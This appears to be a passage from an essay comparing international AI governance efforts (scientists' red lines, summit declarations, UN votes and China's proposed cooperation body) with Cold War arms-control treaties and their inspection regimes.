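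Scientists have agreed on more specific limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scientists came because they were already worried, so their agreement shows that people from different cultures can share this worry, but not how common it is in any culture. They also cannot commit their governments to these limits.

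Governments have signed a series of broader declarations at AI summits:

| Summit declaration | Date | United States | China | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | About 60 countries and organisations |
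| New Delhi | February 2026 | Signed | Signed | More than 80 countries and organisations |

None of these declarations is binding. The Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, while the Paris declaration was more about inclusion and sustainability, so signing it is not evidence of greater concern about loss of control. Britain also refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the text did not deal adequately with national security.

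Japan and South Korea made the same choices as France and Germany at the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. If culture decided who signed, Japan and South Korea should have sided with China. Alliances explain the choices better, since all four countries are American allies, but they can't explain Paris, where the four signed with China while the United States refused. The American government had changed the month before, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

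Decisions at the United Nations show a similar pattern. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the United States and another led by China, both without a vote. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. America's European allies voted with China. The Trump administration rejects governance of AI by international bodies, which explains the American vote better than any view of machine minds.

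Countries divide differently again over military AI. Both the United States and China endorsed a call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the text of a second conference, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the text of a third, in Spain in February 2026. The two countries have very different traditions but made the same choice in Spain, possibly because both have powerful armed forces that they do not want to restrict.

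China has also proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. When Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's pitch is largely about development. Chen reports that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador spoke of bridging "AI divides" and helping other countries share the benefits.

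Membership of the Chinese organisation can help test whether shared beliefs about machines lead countries to cooperate. If they do, Japan and South Korea should be among the countries most likely to join. If alliances and money matter more, those two should stay out, and developing countries in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East should join in the hope of cheap technology, whatever their religions.

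### Arms control between opponents

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about religion, property and the direction of history, and each expected the other's system to fail. They still reached several agreements on nuclear weapons. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on each side's territory and the Soviets offered no more than three.

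France and China both refused to join the test ban. France was an American ally and China was a communist state, but both were still developing nuclear weapons and would have had to stop testing in the atmosphere. They saw the ban as a way to preserve other countries' lead, as a country behind in AI would see a safety agreement.

Even a widely supported ban can fail without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. It behaved like the state in the example that prefers a pact to a shared race but would most like to race alone.

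The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked better for many years. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and for 13 years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk while their Soviet, and later Russian, counterparts lived beside one in Utah. These inspectors are a closer precedent for a pact between rivals than the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compares his embedded evaluators. AI would be harder to inspect, because developers can copy a model in minutes and spread its training across several sites, whereas a missile has to leave the factory through a gate. The largest training runs still need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would probably have to start with the data centres.
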